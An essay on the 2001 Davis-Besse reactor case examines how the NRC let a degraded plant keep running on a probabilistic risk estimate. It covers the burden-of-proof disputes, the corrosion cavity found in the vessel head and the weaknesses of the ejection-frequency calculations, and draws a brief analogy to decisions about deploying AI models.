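# Using Probabilistic Risk Estimates to Justify Continued Operation Despite Known Degradation

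## Reactor risk estimates and the 2001 Davis-Besse decision

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a complicated installation will have a serious accident. The analyst builds a model that combines the frequencies of the failures that start accidents with the probabilities that safety systems and operators fail to stop them. Nuclear regulators use the results, among other things, to decide where their inspectors should spend their time. Sometimes, when a plant shows signs of damage and shutting it down for inspection would be expensive, its operator argues that the computed risk of running it a few weeks longer is too small to require an immediate shutdown.

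The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects commercial reactors, accepted an argument of this kind in late 2001. It let the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio run about seven weeks past the date by which it had asked for an inspection for cracks. The inspection revealed cracks much like those the NRC's staff had predicted, as well as a cavity nobody had predicted, where acid had eaten through six inches of steel. The case is unusually well documented, and it raises the question of when a small computed risk makes ambiguous evidence seem less urgent than it is. AI developers face a version of this question when they argue for deploying a model that has behaved in unintended ways during testing.

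### The vessel head and its nozzles

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor. Uranium fuel heats water inside a steel vessel, and a pressure of more than 2,000 pounds per square inch keeps the water liquid at around 600 degrees Fahrenheit. The hot water flows through pipes to a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water into steam that drives the turbines. The water in the vessel also cools the fuel. If the water escapes and nothing replaces it, the fuel overheats and melts.

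Designers guard against this with several independent barriers, an approach they call defence in depth. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit of the Davis-Besse affair by the US Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), lists the plant's barriers as the fuel with its metal tubing, the reactor vessel, and a steel containment structure inside a concrete building.

The vessel head is a domed steel cap, 18 feet across and about 6 inches thick, bolted to the top of the vessel. At Davis-Besse, 69 vertical tubes called nozzles passed through it. *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (Bergendahl, 2002), the owner's investigation of the damage, reports that 61 of them carried the drives for the control rods, which slow or stop the nuclear reaction when operators lower them into the core. Seven more were spare and one served as a vent. A weld near the inner surface of the head held each nozzle in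 place. The nozzles were made of alloy 600, a nickel alloy that resists ordinary corrosion well but can crack under stress in hot water.

Operators dissolve boric acid in the coolant because boron helps control the reaction, so any leaking coolant contains acid. Usually the escaping water flashes to steam and leaves dry white crystals. These do not corrode the steel, and inspectors can recognize them as a sign of a leak. But if the acid stays wet, it can corrode carbon steel quickly; a 1987 industry study cited by GAO put the rate as high as four inches a year. The reactor vessel head has a thin protective lining of stainless steel on the inside only. The NRC (2002) told members of Congress that the outside is unlined because its surface is normally too hot and dry for the acid to do harm.

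An axial crack runs along the nozzle and lets coolant seep out, but the tube stays in one piece. A circumferential crack runs around the nozzle. If it grows far enough, the pressure in the vessel can snap the remaining metal and force the nozzle out of the head, and coolant then pours out through the hole. Engineers call this a loss-of-coolant accident.

In the 1990s the NRC concluded that nozzle cracking was not an immediate safety concern. The NRC (2001) later restated its reasons: cracks would be mostly axial, they would leak noticeably before a nozzle failed, and inspectors would see the leakage on routine rounds.

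### How a PRA gets from a break to a core damage frequency

If a hole opened in the vessel head, emergency pumps would inject water to replace what escaped. In its answers to Congress, the NRC said the Davis-Besse injection systems could handle a break about twenty times the size of the area that corrosion had weakened. For the core to melt, something has to break and then the emergency systems or their operators also have to fail. Analysts use a PRA to estimate how likely such sequences of failures are.

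The chain starts with an initiating event, the failure that sets off an accident sequence, such as a pipe break that lets coolant escape. The analyst gives it a frequency, so many per reactor per year. Next comes the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), which is the probability of core damage given that this particular initiating event has happened. The product of the two is that event's contribution to the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. In symbols, with *f* for the frequency of each initiating event:

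CDF = *f*₁ × CCDP₁ + *f*₂ × CCDP₂ + …

An example with invented round numbers shows how core damage frequency (CDF) is calculated. Suppose that pipe breaks of a certain size happen once in 1,000 reactor-years, and that one such break in 500 leads to core damage. These breaks contribute 1/1,000 × 1/500, or one core damage accident in 500,000 reactor-years (2 × 10⁻⁶ per year). Suppose also that the plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 50 years, and that one loss in 20,000 leads to core damage. That adds 1/50 × 1/20,000, or 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year. If these were the only ways to damage the core, the CDF would be 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year. A real assessment adds up many more initiating events in the same way.

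If cracks then made a pipe break ten times as frequent, once in 100 reactor-years, the contribution would rise to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The CCDP would not change, because the emergency pumps would work as well as before. A break would be expected within a few working lifetimes, yet the resulting figure, one in 50,000 per year, still sounds tiny. The CCDP scales down whatever frequency the analyst enters, even a mistaken one. If the true break frequency were once in 10 years, the correct result would be 2 × 10⁻⁴, and a reader with nothing to compare the figures to would probably find neither alarming.

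The two factors may also rest on very different evidence. Plants can test pumps and valves repeatedly, but the kind of nozzle crack at issue in 2001 was first discovered that year, so there was no record of how often such cracks severed a nozzle. The estimate for Davis-Besse therefore had to begin with a model of crack growth.

### Oconee and the December deadline

Those cracks appeared at Oconee, a plant with three pressurised water reactors in South Carolina. In February 2001 workers examining the vessel head of Unit 3 saw small deposits of boric acid, less than a cubic inch, around 9 of its 69 nozzles. The operator, Duke Energy, at first thought the cracks causing them were axial or lay below the weld, where they did not threaten the pressure boundary, and began repairs. It found that two nozzles had circumferential cracks, extending about 165 degrees around the tube, only when it tested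 the repaired areas with dye. One of these cracks had gone through the wall. An earlier ultrasonic examination had detected both cracks, but the people reading it had mistaken the signals for harmless surface crazing. In April Duke found a third, much smaller circumferential crack at Unit 2, and on 30 April the NRC alerted all operators of pressurised water reactors in its *Information Notice 2001-05* (2001).

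So a nozzle could be nearly half severed and show almost no sign of it on the outside. In Bulletin 2001-01, sent to the operators of these reactors on 3 August 2001, the NRC acknowledged that the old reasons for waiting no longer held. An NRC bulletin requires operators to reply but not to act. This one drew on an industry ranking that used each reactor's operating time and temperature to estimate how far it was from the condition of Oconee 3. The NRC thought the ranking had "large uncertainties and no predictive capability" but accepted it as a starting point. Of the 69 reactors, twelve, including Davis-Besse, either had cracked nozzles already or ranked as highly susceptible.

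The NRC wanted these twelve reactors inspected by 31 December 2001. Operators who did not plan to meet that date could instead explain why their reactors would continue to satisfy the regulations until they were inspected. The NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, found that the staff had chosen the date because five months gave operators time to use a scheduled shutdown or arrange another. *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003) reproduces this finding but disputes the conclusions the Inspector General drew from it. No calculation supported the date, so when an operator asked for more time, the staff had no good explanation of why 31 December was any safer than 1 January.

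The ranking still held up well. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has often criticised the NRC, reports in *Rapid Regulator Response* (2016) that eight of the twelve most susceptible reactors turned out to have leaking nozzles, and a ninth had cracks that had not yet gone through the wall. He praised the bulletin as fast, sensible triage, but objected that the NRC had set a safety deadline and then let one plant miss it.

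### FirstEnergy's request and the draft shutdown order

The operators of all but two of the twelve reactors agreed to inspect by the end of the year. The exceptions were Davis-Besse and Unit 2 at the D.C. Cook plant. Cook's operator proposed mid-January, and the NRC agreed because the reactor had stood idle for about a month that autumn. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which owned Davis-Besse, proposed to inspect in April 2002, after the refuelling shutdown planned for 31 March. NRC's *FOIA/PA-2002-0229* (2002), an index of documents the agency later released, lists the company's reply of 4 September, which began three months of negotiation.

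The evidence about Davis-Besse was indirect, but most of it suggested that the reactor had cracked nozzles. The same manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, had built six other reactors, and the NRC staff noted that inspections had found cracked nozzles at all six and circumferential cracks at three. Davis-Besse had the hottest vessel head of the seven, and heat encourages this kind of cracking. FirstEnergy had no recent visual examination covering all its nozzles, and GAO reports that one of the company's managers agreed that cracks and leakage were likely. The NRC could get a direct inspection of the nozzles only if the reactor was shut down, and whether it could order a shutdown without that inspection became a legal dispute.

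Judging from the index, NRC staff were setting out a basis for an order by 19 September. They met FirstEnergy repeatedly in October and November, and the company's risk assessment of the nozzle cracks was added to the file on 1 November. The NRC was working on its own estimate at the same time, which kept changing.

On 21 November the commissioners who head the NRC received a draft order that would have shut Davis-Besse down by 31 December. The director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which oversees operating reactors, had sent it through the agency's chief staff official. Near the end of the month the NRC told FirstEnergy that the commissioners had the draft and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut the plant down by 16 February 2002 and to take several temporary measures to reduce the risk until then. At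 a meeting on 28 November it committed to examining every nozzle.

On 29 November the office director decided, on the staff's advice, to accept the February date. The commissioners had received the draft order for information only. When management asked the staff whether running until mid-February worried them, some said yes, but according to GAO none said the cracking was likely extensive enough to eject a nozzle. The NRC based its case for waiting partly on its risk estimate, and concluded that an accident in the meantime was relatively unlikely. It confirmed its acceptance in a letter of 4 December and never issued the order.

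### The cavity

Davis-Besse ran without incident until it shut down in mid-February. The inspection confirmed axial cracks in five nozzles, three of which had cracked through, and a small circumferential crack in one of those three. These findings were within the range the NRC's staff had expected.

On 7 March 2002, workers repairing nozzle 3 removed its lower part and unexpectedly found a cavity in the steel beside it. By Bergendahl's account, the cavity was about 6.6 inches long and 4 to 5 inches across at its widest. Coolant leaking through the cracked nozzle had kept the boric acid wet, and the acid had dissolved the full thickness of the head down to its stainless steel lining. Ultrasonic measurements put the remaining lining at about 0.3 inches thick on average, somewhat more than the design thickness of 3/16 inch (0.19 inches). The lining, which was not designed to hold the reactor's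 pressure, had bulged slightly and begun to crack. If it had given way, coolant would have escaped through the head much as it would after the ejection of a nozzle, and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems.

The risk estimate covered cracked nozzles but not corrosion on this scale. FirstEnergy needed two years and about $640 million to restart the plant.

### Who investigated, and what they were after

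The NRC sent an augmented inspection team, a group it assembles after significant events, to find out what had happened to the metal. The team worked at the plant from 12 March to 5 April 2002 and concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. In a letter issued on 13 March, the NRC required FirstEnergy to determine the root causes itself. A special NRC panel considered whether and when the reactor could restart.

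The NRC also set up a lessons-learned task force to examine its own inspection procedures, policies and communications with the industry. The task force made 51 recommendations in September 2002, most of them about how the NRC oversees plants and spots new technical problems.

The Inspector General examined how the NRC staff had come to allow the delay, and his report of 30 December 2002 criticised their reasons and their record-keeping. Nine days later Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, replied for the whole Commission and rejected most of the findings. He also said that the Inspector General had not challenged the staff's technical assessment, which is correct if Meserve's account of the report is accurate.

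Members of Congress asked GAO why the NRC had failed to identify and prevent the corrosion, whether the process behind the delayed shutdown was credible, and whether the NRC was doing enough to prevent similar problems elsewhere. To answer the second question, GAO engaged three professors of nuclear engineering, who reviewed the NRC's risk calculation and questioned the people who had produced it. GAO did not examine FirstEnergy's conduct, because the NRC's Office of Investigations and the Department of Justice were already investigating what the company had known about the state of its reactor.

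## Deciding what the risk estimate has to prove

In November 2001 the NRC and FirstEnergy were both estimating the risk of running Davis-Besse into the new year, but the NRC had no written test for which results would require it to shut the plant down. A low risk estimate does little to settle whether a plant should keep running until someone decides which event must be unlikely and how unlikely it must be. One side must also carry the burden of proof, meaning that it loses the argument if the evidence is inconclusive.

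The NRC at first placed the burden of proof on the operators. Its August bulletin, *Circumferential Cracking of Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Penetration Nozzles* (2001), required them to justify any plan to inspect a highly susceptible reactor after December. According to the Inspector General's report, reproduced in full in Arora's *Davis-Besse* (2013), the staff's draft shutdown order likewise required FirstEnergy either to shut the reactor down by 31 December or to demonstrate "reasonable assurance" that its nozzles had no significant defects. By the end of November, the staff were instead asking what the NRC could prove about the plant.

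### Two grounds for an order

Steven Long, a senior risk analyst at the NRC, was one of three staff members who wanted to issue the order. He had spent sixteen years bringing risk analysis into the agency's work. Fourteen months after the decision, he wrote to the commissioners because he thought others had misdescribed his dissent. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (Long, 2003), he recalls that the staff had understood for months that an order needed one of two legal grounds. Either the plant was violating a regulatory requirement, or it met every requirement but its risk was still too high to give the public "adequate protection."

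The NRC is legally required to ensure adequate protection, but it has never defined that standard as a particular core damage frequency. An analyst who calculates a plant's frequency therefore has no official limit to compare it with. The NRC does publish numerical guidelines for risk increases that operators propose voluntarily, usually in requests to change their licences. Long recalls hearing repeatedly that a risk above those guidelines would not be sufficient grounds for an order.

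After concluding that the staff had not established either ground, however, managers used the same guidelines to defend leaving the plant running. They reasoned that a risk increase within the guidelines could hardly amount to inadequate protection. An estimate within the guidelines therefore helped to keep the plant open, even though one above them could not have justified closing it.

### Why six leaking plants did not prove a seventh

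A violation looked like the easier ground to establish, because one leaking nozzle would have been enough. The technical specifications, the part of a reactor's licence that sets its operating limits, allowed no leakage through the pressure boundary, the metal that holds in the reactor's coolant. An operator that identified such a leak had to shut the reactor down completely within 30 hours.

But nobody could identify a leak that small while the reactor was running. Plants lose some coolant legitimately through valves and flanges, and operators estimate the total loss by comparing the coolant they should have with the coolant they can account for. GAO notes that this estimate varies from day to day and is sometimes negative. The limit on unidentified leakage was one gallon per minute. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked 0.025 gallons per minute, a fortieth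 of the limit.

The staff therefore had to reason from other plants. All six of the other Babcock and Wilcox reactors had cracked nozzles. Based on that fact alone, and assuming at the outset that every possible rate of cracking was equally likely, the chance of cracks at the seventh reactor would be seven in eight. FirstEnergy had tried until mid-November to persuade the staff that its reactor was different, and had failed. Its own evaluation, presented on 28 November, estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking, depending on the method. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes a slide from an NRC staff briefing given after the decision, in which the staff thought an inspection that day would probably have found the plant in breach of current regulations (NIRS, 2002).

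Managers nevertheless presumed that Davis-Besse complied until someone found an actual leak there. Long accepts this presumption when the NRC wants to cite an operator for a violation, because the amount of permitted leakage is too uncertain to infer a forbidden leak from the total. In its reply to a draft of GAO's report, the NRC (2004) maintained that its staff had believed the regulations were met, and noted that FirstEnergy's past inspections had followed the required engineering code. This reply is consistent with the slide only if meeting the regulations means inspecting as prescribed. The NRC had already said in its bulletin that such inspections might miss these leaks.

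GAO described the result as a Catch-22. The NRC thought it needed proof of a leak before it could order a shutdown, but it could get that proof only by shutting the reactor down. According to GAO, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that an agency that demanded irrefutable proof every time would probably never order a shutdown.

### An order to inspect as a request for information

Long avoided this circularity by changing what the NRC had to establish to issue the order. He argued that an order to inspect enforces a request for information about the plant's condition. The NRC is not accusing the operator of anything, so it need not show that a violation exists. The request is also not a "backfit", the NRC's term for a new requirement imposed on an existing plant, which the agency normally has to justify with a formal analysis. He thought this exemption was logical because the analysis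 would need the information that the NRC was asking for.

Long did not dispute the NRC's policy of weighing the burden of such a request against its importance. He said that judgement had to make up for the missing proof, and that the staff had plenty to base it on. Besides the evidence from the six sister plants, they knew that undetected leaks at Oconee had produced cracks about half the size needed to eject a nozzle, and that Davis-Besse might have been leaking in the same place for a long time. He also found it ironic that managers would not use statistics from other plants to judge whether Davis-Besse was leaking, yet relied on a risk assessment built from laboratory experiments and data from other plants.

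This last point is hard to rebut, because if evidence from elsewhere is good enough to support the claim that an accident is unlikely, it is odd to rule it out when it suggests that the plant is leaking. Long's case is weaker where it relies on the word "information". FirstEnergy could supply this information only by stopping the reactor, at considerable cost, so the order would have had much the same effect on the company whatever the NRC called it. That affects how good a reason the NRC needed, but the order was still not an accusation that required proof.

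It is also unclear how much of a legal obstacle the order faced. The director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation told the Inspector General that he had lacked a regulatory basis for it, even though he had written in the covering memorandum that running past December without an inspection was unacceptable. A senior NRC attorney said that his office considered the order lawful. The NRC later told GAO that nobody had raised a legal objection and that legal weakness was not the stated reason for dropping the order. Meserve reported that no senior staff member remembered the director expressing legal doubts.

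### What a limit on core damage would tolerate

The other ground, inadequate protection, required some idea of how much risk is too much. Long inferred that any limit the NRC had in mind must be above a CDF of 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor per year, because the agency knew that some plants' own estimates were significantly higher and had not required those plants to reduce them. He then asked what such a limit would allow across the country's 69 pressurised water reactors.

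Suppose that two of the 69 eject a nozzle every year. The average ejection frequency is 2/69, or about one in 35 per reactor per year. Long's figures imply a CCDP of about 3 × 10⁻³. The average increase in CDF is therefore

2/69 × 3 × 10⁻³ ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor per year.

This is still below 1 × 10⁻⁴. A regulator applying that limit could conclude that the public was adequately protected even if nozzles were ejected from two reactors every year. A third ejection each year would raise the average above the limit, to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

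Emergency pumps are there to protect the core after an ejection, and on these figures two ejections a year would damage a core somewhere in the country about once in 170 years. A defender of the limit could cite that figure, but the NRC's regulations do not let an operator make up for a weak vessel with good pumps. One of its general design criteria requires the pressure boundary to have an "extremely low probability" of abnormal leakage and of gross rupture, and the principle of defence in depth requires each barrier to be sound in its own right. Two ruptures a year among 69 reactors would not meet the "extremely low probability" criterion on any ordinary reading. When the NRC explained its decision a year later, it said that FirstEnergy had not needed to show strict conformance with this criterion. Long objected that the agency had replaced a published rule with a looser one without announcing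 the change or asking for public comment.

The average also doesn't show which plant is at high risk. An analyst who knew which reactor was about to eject a nozzle could assign it a CDF of about 3 × 10⁻³, thirty times the limit. A general model of nozzle cracking could not have identified that reactor, and Long pointed out that analysts regularly fail to predict which plant will next rupture a steam generator tube. If the model does not distinguish between reactors, a limit on its output will rarely identify the one that needs inspecting.

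### Two votes on two questions

The meeting of 28 November shows how much the choice of test mattered. According to the Inspector General's report, an associate director first asked the staff whether to accept FirstEnergy's offer to run until 16 February or go ahead with the order. Three people voted for the order. He then asked whether they thought Davis-Besse would eject a nozzle or have another serious event before that date. Everyone agreed that an ejection was unlikely.

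The Inspector General recorded the second vote as unanimous agreement that there was no significant safety concern, and Meserve relied heavily on this in defending the Commission. Long, who had voted both times, denied this and said he had agreed only that an ejection was unlikely. An event can be unlikely without having the extremely low probability that the design criterion requires. By his account, the managers had opposed the order in the first vote and the technical reviewers had supported it. But the three dissenters told the director the next day that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal differing opinion.

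### Absolute proof and the cost of a shutdown

The Inspector General concluded that the NRC appeared to have informally adopted an unreasonably high burden, requiring "absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would shut a plant down. The regulations allowed the agency to act if it lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. Many of the staff he interviewed were unwilling to act without proof of a violation. One senior official said that litigation was burdensome, so the agency tried to make sure it would win and hesitated over "gray" cases.

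The worry about litigation was misplaced in this case. FirstEnergy's president told the Inspector General that he had offered to shut the plant down before 31 December if the NRC's technical staff was still unconvinced, and that a phone call would have been enough. The director confirmed that the company had told the NRC it would shut down voluntarily if the agency found it necessary.

The Inspector General also found that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The company had told senior officials what an extra shutdown would cost and warned that it might affect the winter electricity supply in northwestern Ohio. Reducing unnecessary burdens on operators was one of the NRC's performance goals, and the director said he could properly consider a company's business case as long as safety was maintained. Some reasons for the delay were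 practical. One engineer believed the country had only two sets of the necessary inspection equipment, so a reactor shut down in December might have stood idle for six weeks waiting for one.

Meserve rejected both findings on the Commission's behalf. He wrote that the bulletin had expressly allowed operators to justify a later date, and that FirstEnergy had done so. Only the timing of the inspection was in dispute, and the staff had considered cost only after satisfying themselves about safety. He agreed that an order based on a breach of the leakage rule would have required proof of a leak, but said that the staff had never meant to use that basis. An order based on a lack of reasonable assurance, he said, did not require absolute proof.

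He is right about the bulletin, and he and the Inspector General agree on the legal standard. They disagree about whether the staff applied it, and on that question the interviews are better evidence than a statement of what the law permits. GAO also concluded that the NRC had set an "unrealistically high standard of evidence", although it did not necessarily question the decision itself. The evidence about cost is weaker, because the NRC had kept so few records of its deliberations that GAO could neither support nor refute the Inspector General's finding.

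### Where the burden falls now

GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, including standards for judging the quality of evidence. The NRC declined, saying its existing rules were sufficient in the vast majority of situations. Where the rules did not settle a case, it said, its most senior managers would decide after consulting the staff, which leaves whoever holds those positions at the time to choose what a risk estimate has to prove.

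US practice is more definite for everyday damage. An operator who finds a safety component degraded makes an operability determination, which means judging whether the component could still do its job if an accident happened. If the plant's staff reasonably expect that it could, the reactor may keep running. Otherwise they must declare the component inoperable and, within the time the technical specifications allow, either repair it or shut down the reactor. Under the NRC's inspection guidance, a low accident probability is not a reason to call a component operable, because the determination starts from the assumption that the accident has begun.

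An operator who knows that continuing to run the plant would breach a technical specification can ask the NRC for enforcement discretion, meaning that the NRC would not enforce the specification for a short period. The request may include a risk estimate. The operator has to justify the request, and the NRC can refuse it.

If FirstEnergy had known of a single leaking nozzle in November 2001, it would have had 30 hours to shut down unless it could persuade the NRC to grant an exception. But it had not examined all its nozzles recently, so a leak was still only a probability, and the NRC's managers believed the burden of proof was on them. A regulator can prevent this by deciding in advance that strong evidence from similar plants shifts that burden to the operator until it has inspected its own plant.

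## Estimating how likely the degraded part is to fail

The risk argument for Davis-Besse started with an estimate of how often a reactor in its condition would eject a nozzle. There were no past ejections to count, so FirstEnergy's analysts worked from the leaks that inspectors had found. They estimated how often nozzles start to leak, and how often a leak goes unnoticed long enough for a crack to sever the tube. The NRC used most of this calculation, changed two things, and got a figure about eight times as high. GAO's consultants later reconstructed both versions as far as the surviving documents allowed.

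### From sixteen leaks to an ejection frequency

By the autumn of 2001, inspectors had found sixteen leaking nozzles at five of the six sister plants. FirstEnergy assumed that all sixteen had begun to leak during the last two fuel cycles, the periods of about 18 months between refuelling shutdowns. That gave a leak frequency of

16 leaks ÷ (5 plants × 2 cycles × 1.5 years) = 16 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.1 per reactor-year.

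The sixteen leaks were observed, but the 15 reactor-years were assumed, and the estimated frequency depends directly on that assumption. The frequency would halve if the leaks had built up over four cycles and double if they had all appeared in one. A longer period would lower the estimate, but it would also mean that the cracks had been growing unnoticed for longer.

The company then grouped the nozzles by how well inspectors had seen them during the plant's tenth, eleventh and twelfth refuelling shutdowns. Inspectors had not examined 15 of them in the tenth and eleventh, had missed 5 more in the twelfth, and had examined the other 45 every time. The company divided the 1.1 leaks a year among these groups in proportion to their size, which gave them about 0.25, 0.08 and 0.76.

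For each group, the analysts drew an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever an event may or may not happen. For example, inspectors may notice or miss the leak, and a crack they miss may or may not grow enough to sever the nozzle. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of that outcome. FirstEnergy's trees continued to core damage, but without that last step they give 2.58 × 10⁻³ ejections per reactor-year, or about one every 390 reactor-years. Roughly one leak in 430 would end in an ejection.

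### The four nozzles at the centre

The three groups include 65 of Davis-Besse's 69 nozzles. FirstEnergy left out the four at the centre of the head because an analysis by Structural Integrity Associates, an engineering firm, had found no demonstrable gap between those nozzles and the steel around them. The company therefore considered the four immune to circumferential cracking, presumably because leaked coolant needs a gap to reach the outside of a nozzle above the weld.

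A visual inspection can reveal a leak only if coolant escapes through the gap around the nozzle and leaves crystals on top of the head. In August, Cook (2001) had circulated a draft of FirstEnergy's reply to the bulletin in *Response to NRC Bulletin 2001-01*. The draft argued that heat and pressure would open a gap around even the tightest-fitting nozzle, so any leak should show. If the central nozzles really had no gap, a leak there might leave nothing for an inspector to see, and the company would have had no visual check on the nozzles it was treating as safe.

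Excluding the four central nozzles had little effect on the estimated ejection frequency, even though all three nozzles that inspectors later found leaking were among them. FirstEnergy still assigned the full 1.1 leaks a year to the plant and spread them over the other 65 nozzles. Counting the four as unexamined would have raised the unexamined group's share of the leaks from 15/65 to 19/69, and the ejection frequency by a fifth at most.

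### Credit for past inspections

FirstEnergy assumed a probability of 0.05 that an inspection would miss a leaking nozzle. It cited an analysis by Framatome, a reactor services company, that estimated how often people make mistakes in this kind of task. Framatome's figures were higher, at 0.06 for the tenth shutdown, 0.065 for the eleventh and 0.11 after that. GAO's consultants found no explanation for the lower figure. When they corrected it, the ejection frequency rose about 2 per cent, from 2.58 × 10⁻³ to 2.64 × 10⁻³.

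Both sets of figures give the inspections a great deal of credit. If a nozzle leaks through all three inspections and we multiply the chances of missing it each time, the leak escapes notice once in 8,000 times with FirstEnergy's figure and about once in 2,300 times with Framatome's. Either way, the nozzles that inspectors had examined every time add almost nothing to the estimate.

Multiplying also assumes that the inspections are independent, but whatever hides a leak in one shutdown may well hide it in the next. Cook describes how inspectors at Davis-Besse pushed a small camera on a pole through openings at the base of the structure above the head. In April 1998 they saw an uneven layer of boric acid with brown and white lumps. Two years later they found more boric acid beneath five leaking flanges, the joints that connect the drives to the nozzles. The draft says they inspected about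 90 per cent of the nozzles that year and saw no sign of a nozzle leak. But the deposits at Oconee had been tiny, and a 95 per cent chance of spotting anything so small among the flange deposits seems optimistic.

### How the NRC changed the figure

The NRC's staff kept FirstEnergy's crack growth and failure rates but gave the inspections no credit for finding cracks. This raised the estimated ejection frequency to 3.4 × 10⁻² per reactor-year, thirteen times the company's figure. The NRC's own warning about ordinary inspections supported the change.

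Jin Chung, an NRC risk analyst, then lowered the result to 2.0 × 10⁻². More than two years later, the agency explained that he had wanted to "reflect best estimate rather than 75 percentile fracture mechanics." Fracture mechanics is the theory of how cracks grow under stress, and the remark seems to mean that the original growth rates were deliberately high. Removing a pessimistic assumption can be reasonable, but this explanation does not show why the right reduction was about 40 per cent. According to GAO's consultants, it was the best description of the adjustment that the NRC could give.

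For comparison, the frequency of a medium-sized break in the coolant system from ordinary causes was 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year in the NRC's existing model of Davis-Besse.

| Estimate | Ejections per reactor-year | Average interval | Multiple of the ordinary break frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | 2.58 × 10⁻³ | 390 years | 65 |
| NRC, no credit for inspections | 3.4 × 10⁻² | 29 years | 850 |
| NRC, after the "best estimate" reduction | 2.0 × 10⁻² | 50 years | 500 |

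NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* acknowledges "some increase" in the frequency of loss-of-coolant accidents from the possible cracking, but maintains that the increase did not warrant an immediate shutdown. The agency itself estimated a 500-fold increase for breaks of this size.

Operating experience could not show which estimate was right. Even at 3.4 × 10⁻² per reactor-year, the expected number of nozzle ejections at the sister plants in 15 reactor-years was only about 0.5, so the absence of any ejection was consistent with all three estimates. The estimates differed because the analysts made different assumptions.

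The NRC told the consultants that it believed its core damage results were accurate "to within a factor of 2 or 3", but gave no basis for this and had done no uncertainty analysis. The claim is hard to accept because core damage frequency rises in proportion to ejection frequency, and the decision about inspection credit alone had changed the ejection frequency by a factor of thirteen. The consultants thought the error was probably large enough to make the results of questionable value, even before they considered the corrosion the results left out.

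### The analysis the NRC set aside

The NRC lacked the expertise to calculate an ejection probability itself, but it had an analysis separate from FirstEnergy's, made by William Shack of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Shack estimated how many nozzles were cracked, how the cracks varied in size and how fast they grew. He calculated how long a crack would take to sever the nozzle from its starting size and growth rate. He then used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, to turn the failure times into a probability of failure that changed over time.

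This kind of simulation can capture the unusually fast cracks that a single typical growth rate leaves out. Suppose nine cracks in ten would take twenty years to sever a nozzle and the tenth would take two. An analyst who considered only the typical crack would predict no ejections for twenty years, although a tenth of the cracks would cause ejections within two years. The NRC's "best estimate" reduction has the same problem, because the best estimate of how fast a crack grows does not necessarily give the best estimate of how often nozzles fail.

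The NRC apparently set Shack's results aside because it regarded them as preliminary. The NRC's index of released documents lists his estimates from July onwards, including emails titled "Reconsideration of the Davis Besse Analysis" (17 October), "More Numerology" (30 October) and "One Last Shot" (4 November). These subject lines are weak evidence, but they suggest that he was still revising the work a few weeks before the decision.

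It was reasonable to be cautious about Argonne's unfinished work, but the figure the NRC used instead was no more finished. That figure also depended on crack growth and failure rates supplied by the company that wanted to keep operating, so it was not an independent check on the company's estimate. If managers had seen Argonne's results beside it, they would at least have had some idea of how much competent analysts could disagree.

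The staff later lost track of which source they had used. In some documents, the NRC credited Shack with the ejection probability, although it did not match the values he had supplied. GAO's consultants drew on interviews with about a dozen people closely involved in the case, who attributed the figure to Argonne, FirstEnergy or outside engineering firms.

### Averages and the worst plant

Long, the dissenting NRC analyst, had a more basic objection to these calculations. He wrote that analysts were using "conservatively biased averages" of laboratory data without a realistic idea of how high the risk might be at an individual plant. Even if they had known the highest plausible value, they could not have determined which plant had it. A somewhat pessimistic average does not solve this problem, because the value at the worst plant may be far higher.

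The pooled leak frequency averages over plants with very different leak counts. *PWR Materials Reliability Program, Interim Alloy 600 Safety Assessments* (2001), a report from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, lists nine leaking control rod nozzles at Oconee 3 by March 2001, but only one each at Oconee 1 and Arkansas Nuclear One. FirstEnergy assumed three years per plant, which gives Oconee 3 three leaks a year and each of the other two one every three years, none of them close to the pooled figure of 1.1. If Davis-Besse resembled Oconee 3, its leak frequency would be nearly three times the pooled figure, and every ejection frequency calculated from it would rise by the same factor.

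An average is a fair estimate for a particular plant only if nothing known sets that plant apart, and there were reasons to think Davis-Besse was worse than average. Its vessel head was unusually hot, and the industry's ranking put it only 3.1 years of full-power operation behind Oconee 3. The pooled rate implied that one or two of its nozzles had begun leaking since April 2000, but one of FirstEnergy's own estimates was that 8.8 were leaking. Some of those leaks might have begun earlier, but the gap is large enough to need explaining.

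Long may have been slightly too pessimistic about identifying the worst plants, since the ranking did identify those most likely to leak. But the NRC could not use it to estimate how often any of them would eject a nozzle. Long thought that reliable estimates for individual plants would require inspection data, which the NRC had asked FirstEnergy to collect.

The industry's later work supports him on this. Structural Integrity Associates began building a fuller model for EPRI in September 2001. Slides published by the NRC show that, two years later, the model combined inspection results from many plants with the spread of laboratory growth rates and the chance that inspectors would detect a crack. The industry intended to use the model to decide how often to inspect.

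The NRC's lessons-learned task force had recommended that the agency evaluate methods for estimating the risk from deteriorating passive components, which are parts that work without moving, such as vessel heads. According to GAO, the agency had postponed this work indefinitely by May 2004 because it lacked resources.

### What a reviewer should ask

A reviewer can test an estimate like this without rebuilding the whole model:

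- How many failures or warning signs have people actually observed, and who chose the number of years to divide them by?
- Which parts did the analyst exclude, and would an inspection reveal damage in them if the reason for excluding them were wrong?
- What happens to the answer if past inspections get no credit?
- How unevenly are the failures spread across the plants in the average, and what is known about where this plant falls?
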